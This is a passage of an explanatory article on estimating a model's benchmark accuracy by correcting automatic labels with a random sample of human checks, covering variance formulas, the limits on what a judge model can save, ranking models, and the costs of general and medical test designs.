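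In a benchmark, each question gives the tested model an automatic score f, which is 1 if its answer matches the automatic label and 0 if not. For a random sample of n questions, people work out the correct answer, which gives a human score y. If the whole set has N questions, then

corrected accuracy = average of f over the N questions + average of (y − f) over the n checked questions

variance = Var(f) ÷ N + Var(y − f) ÷ n

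Suppose a model has an automatic accuracy of 0.70 on 16,800 questions, the size of SAGE, and people check 350 of them. They find 35 right answers that were automatically labeled wrong and 7 wrong answers that were automatically labeled right. The human and automatic labels therefore disagree on 42 of the 350 questions (12%), and accuracy on this sample is (35 − 7) ÷ 350, or 0.08, higher with the human labels. Adding this difference to the automatic accuracy of 0.70 gives a corrected accuracy of 0.78.

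| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scores | 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 16,800 | 0.000012 |
| Human-minus-automatic differences | (0.12 − 0.08²) ÷ 350 | 0.000325 |
| Total | | 0.000337 |

The standard error is the square root of the total, about 0.018. The 350 human labels alone would also give 0.78, but with a standard error of √(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 350), or 0.022. Matching the smaller error without the automatic set would take about 510 human labels, so each human label used with the automatic set is worth about 1.5 used alone. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 350 human labels, so a larger automatic set would hardly reduce it.

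If the model scored 85% on the original questions, the correction would cut its robustness drop from 15 points to 7. The earlier formula for wrong labels assumed that a model's errors were spread evenly over the wrong options. This method doesn't need that assumption, because the sample directly measures how much the bad labels change the model's score.

People will also find questions with no single correct answer, which have no human score. The builder can exclude them by dividing the share of all questions that are valid and answered correctly by the share that are valid, using a corrected average to estimate each share.

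### Choosing which questions to check

The checked questions have to be a random sample of the whole set. Checking only the answers marked wrong would catch most of the bad labels but make the correction too large. In the example, a third of those answers were actually right, so the average difference would be 0.33 and the "corrected" accuracy would be an impossible 1.03.

The automatic labels also have to be independent of the human ones. A builder who trains a verifier on 350 human judgements and then uses the same 350 to correct it will underestimate its errors, because the verifier has already learned from those cases. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) found that when these conditions are met, the method's confidence intervals contain the true value as often as they should, while those of an earlier method often do not.

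### When the correction makes things worse

The plain correction can do worse than ignoring the automatic labels. Suppose a second model has a true accuracy of 95%, and its automatic and human scores also disagree on 12% of questions. The differences between the two scores then vary more than the human scores do, so using the automatic scores makes the estimate noisier.

Later versions of the method avoid this with a weight, λ:

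corrected accuracy = average y on the checked questions + λ × (average f on the whole set − average f on the checked questions)

With λ = 1 this is the plain correction, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The best value is

λ = Cov(y, f) ÷ ((1 + n ÷ N) × Var(f))

| | Model at 78% | Model at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic accuracy | 70% | 85% |
| Standard error, 350 human labels alone | 2.2 points | 1.2 points |
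| Standard error, plain correction | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Best weight | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Standard error, weighted correction | 1.6 points | 1.1 points |
| Value of each human label | 1.95 | 1.2 |

The weighted correction helps the first model considerably, but it helps the second only as much as about 70 extra labels would. The builder has to estimate λ from the checked questions, so the result is less reliable when few questions are checked.

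### The limit on what a model judge can save

How far could a cleverer method go? Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that it could not go much further. They call the model that supplies the automatic scores a judge. If ρ is the correlation between the automatic and human scores, no unbiased method of this kind can make a human label worth more than

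1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

The weighted correction approaches this maximum as the automatic set grows. For the model at 78%, ρ² is 0.498 and the maximum is 1.99, and the correction is already close to it.

Their main result is that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 if the judge's scores match the true ones at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model answers correctly. Automatic labels, however many there are, can then at most double the value of each human label.

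A model with 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, shows why. A judge with 90% agreement makes 100 mistakes of its own, and their value depends on the kind of mistake:

| The judge's 100 mistakes | Real errors found | False alarms | Value of each human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All false alarms | 100 | 100 | 1.8 |
| Half false alarms, half missed errors | 50 | 50 | 1.25 |
| All missed errors | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

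Even in the best case, half the answers the judge marks wrong are right. The agreement rate is 90% in every row, so a high agreement rate does not show that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed.

The limit applies only when each answer is either right or wrong, the builder picks the checked questions at random, the method does not use a question's content to predict where the judge will fail, and judging is about as hard as answering. If the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model, the limit rises to 2 ÷ ε, where ε is the judge's number of mistakes divided by the model's. In the worked example, ε is 12 ÷ 22, which gives a limit of 3.7. The actual maximum was 1.99, so the limit can be well above what is achievable.

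Dorner and colleagues usually found smaller savings on real data when they used leading 2024 models to judge others on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. With right-or-wrong judgements, these judges more than doubled the value of a human label only when they assessed Llama 2-7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of a plain verdict helped, but it did not double the value when Llama 3.1-405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. In the earlier studies they review, the gain rarely exceeded 50%.

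These models are old, but the argument depends only on how the judge compares with the tested model. The same applies to a benchmark labeled by a language model. With about 87% of its labels correct, it can be fairly useful for testing a model with 70% accuracy, but much less useful for one with 95%.

### Ways around the limit

Giving some questions a higher chance of a human check than others can help, provided the builder knows each question's chance. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) send more questions to the expensive rater where the cheap one is likely to be wrong. If a checked question had a 10% chance of selection, the difference between its human and automatic labels counts ten times, which removes the bias from uneven selection. For a set like SAGE, a builder could check more of the scenario-refinement variants, which the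 verifier often rejected, and fewer simple restatements.

They tested this by estimating how often Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model serving as the expensive rater, would prefer GPT-4's answers to Claude 2.1's. The method needed about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater alone would have required for the same precision. That is a saving of more than a factor of two, but the test involved no human ratings, and the cheap rater was a smaller model trained to predict Gemini's verdicts. The gains were also smaller when the first 200 examples had to go to the expensive rater to find out how reliable the cheap one was, as they would for a builder starting in a new field.

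Another approach estimates the judge's two error rates separately. If a judge marks a share t of right answers as right, and a share u of wrong answers as right, then

true accuracy = (automatic accuracy − u) ÷ (t − u)

In the worked example t is 0.87 and u is 0.09, which again gives 0.78. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses these rates in a more elaborate estimate and lets them differ between kinds of output. That could matter for a robustness set, where a judge may be reliable on typos but poor on negations.

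Neither approach makes a weak judge strong. In *Evaluating Agentic Learning Harness Capabilities Without Labels via the Scaling Hypothesis* (2026), models compared pairs of answers in an email-classification task. Judges as strong as the model under test picked the better answer 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. When judges compared their own answers with those of a stronger model, they picked the better answer only 25% of the time, because they tended to prefer their own. This is only one task, but it suggests that using an older, weaker model to certify a newer one is risky.

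### From one score to a comparison

A buyer usually wants to know which model is better, and uncorrected labels can produce a badly wrong ranking. Dorner and colleagues took Claude Sonnet's answers to MMLU and corrected some of the wrong ones, creating artificial models that were strictly better. When GPT-4 supplied the labels, the better versions ranked lower, because a corrected answer counts as an error if GPT-4 made the same mistake as Sonnet.

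They also show that a judge with an agreement rate of r can misstate a model's score by up to 1 − r in either direction. Without further assumptions, its ranking of two models is guaranteed to be correct only if their scores differ by more than 2 × (1 − r), which is 24 percentage points at 88% agreement.

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) applies the correction to RAG systems, which answer questions from a collection of documents. A language model writes questions and answers from the user's documents, along with wrong answers and mismatched passages. *ARES* trains three small models on these examples to judge whether the retrieved passage is relevant, whether the answer is faithful to it, and whether the answer addresses the question. People then label about 150 examples from the field, and the difference between their labels and the models' labels gives the correction.

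The ARES paper tests its ranking on nine mock systems with known success rates from 70% to 90%, spaced 2.5 points apart. It reports that ARES can distinguish systems only a few points apart and needs 78% fewer annotations than the baseline. However, 150 human labels alone give a margin of error of about 6.4 points at a success rate of 80%, and even if they were as informative as 300, the margin would still be 4.5 points.

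The human labels probably have little effect on the ranking. The same 150 examples appear to be used for every system, in which case the plain correction adds the same number to every score and leaves the order unchanged. The order then comes from the judges, and is right only if their bias is about the same for every system. The large saving may also come mainly from not labelling each system's answers separately, so it need not contradict the limit of one half. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also used the human labels to decide when to stop training the judges, so the judges are not fully independent of the labels.

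Once people have established the right answers to 350 questions in a multiple-choice robustness set, a program can rescore any model on them and give each model its own correction without more human labeling.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) corrects the difference between two systems' scores directly. For each question, it subtracts the second system's score from the first's, once with human scores and once with automatic ones, and applies the weighted formula to these differences. When the automatic set is much larger than the human sample, the share of human labels saved is about ρ², where ρ is now the correlation between the human and automatic differences.

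Suppose that on 350 checked questions, only model P is right on 12% and only model Q is right on 8%. P leads by 4 points, but the margin of error is 4.7 points, so the lead could be due to chance. If ρ² is 0.4, adding the automatic scores from all 16,800 questions cuts the margin to 3.6 points. If P still leads by 4 points, the lead is statistically significant.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on six sets of machine translations with human ratings, repeatedly hiding most of the ratings. One language-model metric, used without correction, gave very narrow 95% intervals that contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone. Comparing systems on different sentences increased the variance by 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset, so all models should answer the same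 questions.

They also found that the standard significance test can produce too many false positives when there are few human labels. They propose a permutation test instead, which randomly flips the signs of the differences many times and counts how often a gap as large as the observed one appears. This test detects fewer real differences but is safer with small samples.

A cheap judge with a correction can also be better value than an expensive one. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found this when using judges to pick the best few models from a larger group, although only the leading judge identified all of them. It warns that the price advantage changes with vendors' prices and prompt length.

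### What the correction cannot repair

The corrected score estimates what the human checkers would have found if they had checked the whole set, so any fault in the questions or in the checkers' judgment also affects it.

If a topic is missing from the automatic set, it is missing from the random sample too. Suppose a tenth of a hospital's questions are about doses for children, and the model scores 40% on those and 78% on the rest. Its real accuracy is about 74%, but it will score 78% on a set without those questions, however many labels people check.

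Unrealistic alterations cause the same problem. A perfectly labelled set of typos would have missed the legal weaknesses that Hu and colleagues found. The machine-written questions that van Elburg and colleagues studied were easier and more precise than those of real users, and correcting the answers would not make the questions more realistic. The remedy is to collect some real questions, even if too few to form a benchmark, and compare their topics and wording with those of the automatic set.

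Some of the checks should also cover rejected questions, because a sample of accepted questions cannot show whether the verifier discarded valid but difficult ones.

Checkers without the necessary expertise are harder to detect because their labels define the right answer. Suppose the checkers choose a wrong answer to 10% of four-option medical questions, and the model's true accuracy is 78%. By the earlier formula for wrong labels, its corrected accuracy would be about 71%. With 350 checks the margin of error would be about 4 points, so the interval would seem reasonably narrow but exclude the true accuracy. Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit also applies to crowd workers, whose labels are worth little compared with an expert's if the workers' majority vote is less accurate than the tested model. Crowd workers could still serve as the cheap rater, with clinicians checking a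 random sample of their labels.

### What the designs cost

The following comparison assumes that a language model writes all the questions and that the builder wants to estimate one model's robust accuracy to within 3 points, with 95% confidence. It also assumes that the evaluated model's true accuracy is 78% and that the automatic labels are as good as in the worked example.

| Assumed price | General test | Medical test |
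|---|---|---|
| Writing, automatically checking and running one question | 2 cents | 10 cents |
| Human check of one question | $1 (one person, five minutes at $12 an hour) | $25 (three clinicians, five minutes each at $100 an hour) |

The 2 cents is slightly more than SAGE's cost per variant when a trained verifier already exists. Someone building a medical benchmark would probably have to use a large general model instead. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports a cost of about $4,000 for 100,000 GPT-4 judgements, or 4 cents each. One call to write the question and another to check it would cost 8 cents, and the remaining 2 cents are for running the tested model. Current prices may differ a lot, but this hardly affects the medical total.

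Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues derive the best share of questions to send to people. For the plain correction it is

share checked = √((automatic price ÷ human price) × D ÷ (V − D))

where D is the rate of disagreement (0.12) and V is the variance of the human scores (0.78 × 0.22, or 0.172). This gives 22% for the general test. If D is close to V or larger, people should check everything, as they should for the model at 95%. With the weighted correction, the same reasoning gives

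share checked = √((automatic price ÷ human price) × (1 − ρ²) ÷ ρ²)

or 14% for the general test and 6% for the medical one. The table uses these shares.

| Design | General test | Medical test |
|---|---|---|
| All automatic | $18 for 896 questions | $90 for 896 questions |
| All human-checked | $750 for 733 questions | $18,400 for 733 questions |
| Mixed | $480 for 2,954 questions, 420 of them checked | $10,400 for 6,156 questions, 391 of them checked |

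The all-automatic design is cheap, but it estimates accuracy at about 70%, which is 8 points too low. Adding questions would make the estimate more precise without correcting that error. The design is good enough for finding failures that someone will then read, or for separating models that are very far apart in accuracy, but no one should rely on its scores.

For the general test, having people check every question is probably the best choice. The mixed design saves only $270, and a few hours of a researcher's time on the statistics could easily cost that much. A fully checked set is also simpler to explain and reuse. If people also wrote the questions, each would cost at least another dollar or two at ANLI's rates.

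For the medical test, the mixed design saves about $8,000 and is clearly worth the extra work if the automatic labels are that good. They may well be worse in medicine, and the saving shrinks as models improve. For a model at 95%, checking every question would cost about $5,100 and the mixed design $4,400. Neither total includes recruiting the clinicians or writing their guidelines, which would cost about the same in both designs.

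Before committing the whole budget, the builder can get a rough estimate of ρ² by paying clinicians $2,500 to check a first random batch of 100 questions. If the estimate is near 0.5, the rest of the money should go on a mixed design. If it is below about 0.2, checking every question costs little more than a mixed design. The first 100 checks count towards the final sample either way.

A hospital with a total budget of $2,500 could check 94 of about 1,480 questions and measure accuracy to within about 6 points, compared with 8 points if it spent everything on fully checked questions. A 6-point margin may be enough to reject a model that fails badly, but not to choose between two good ones.
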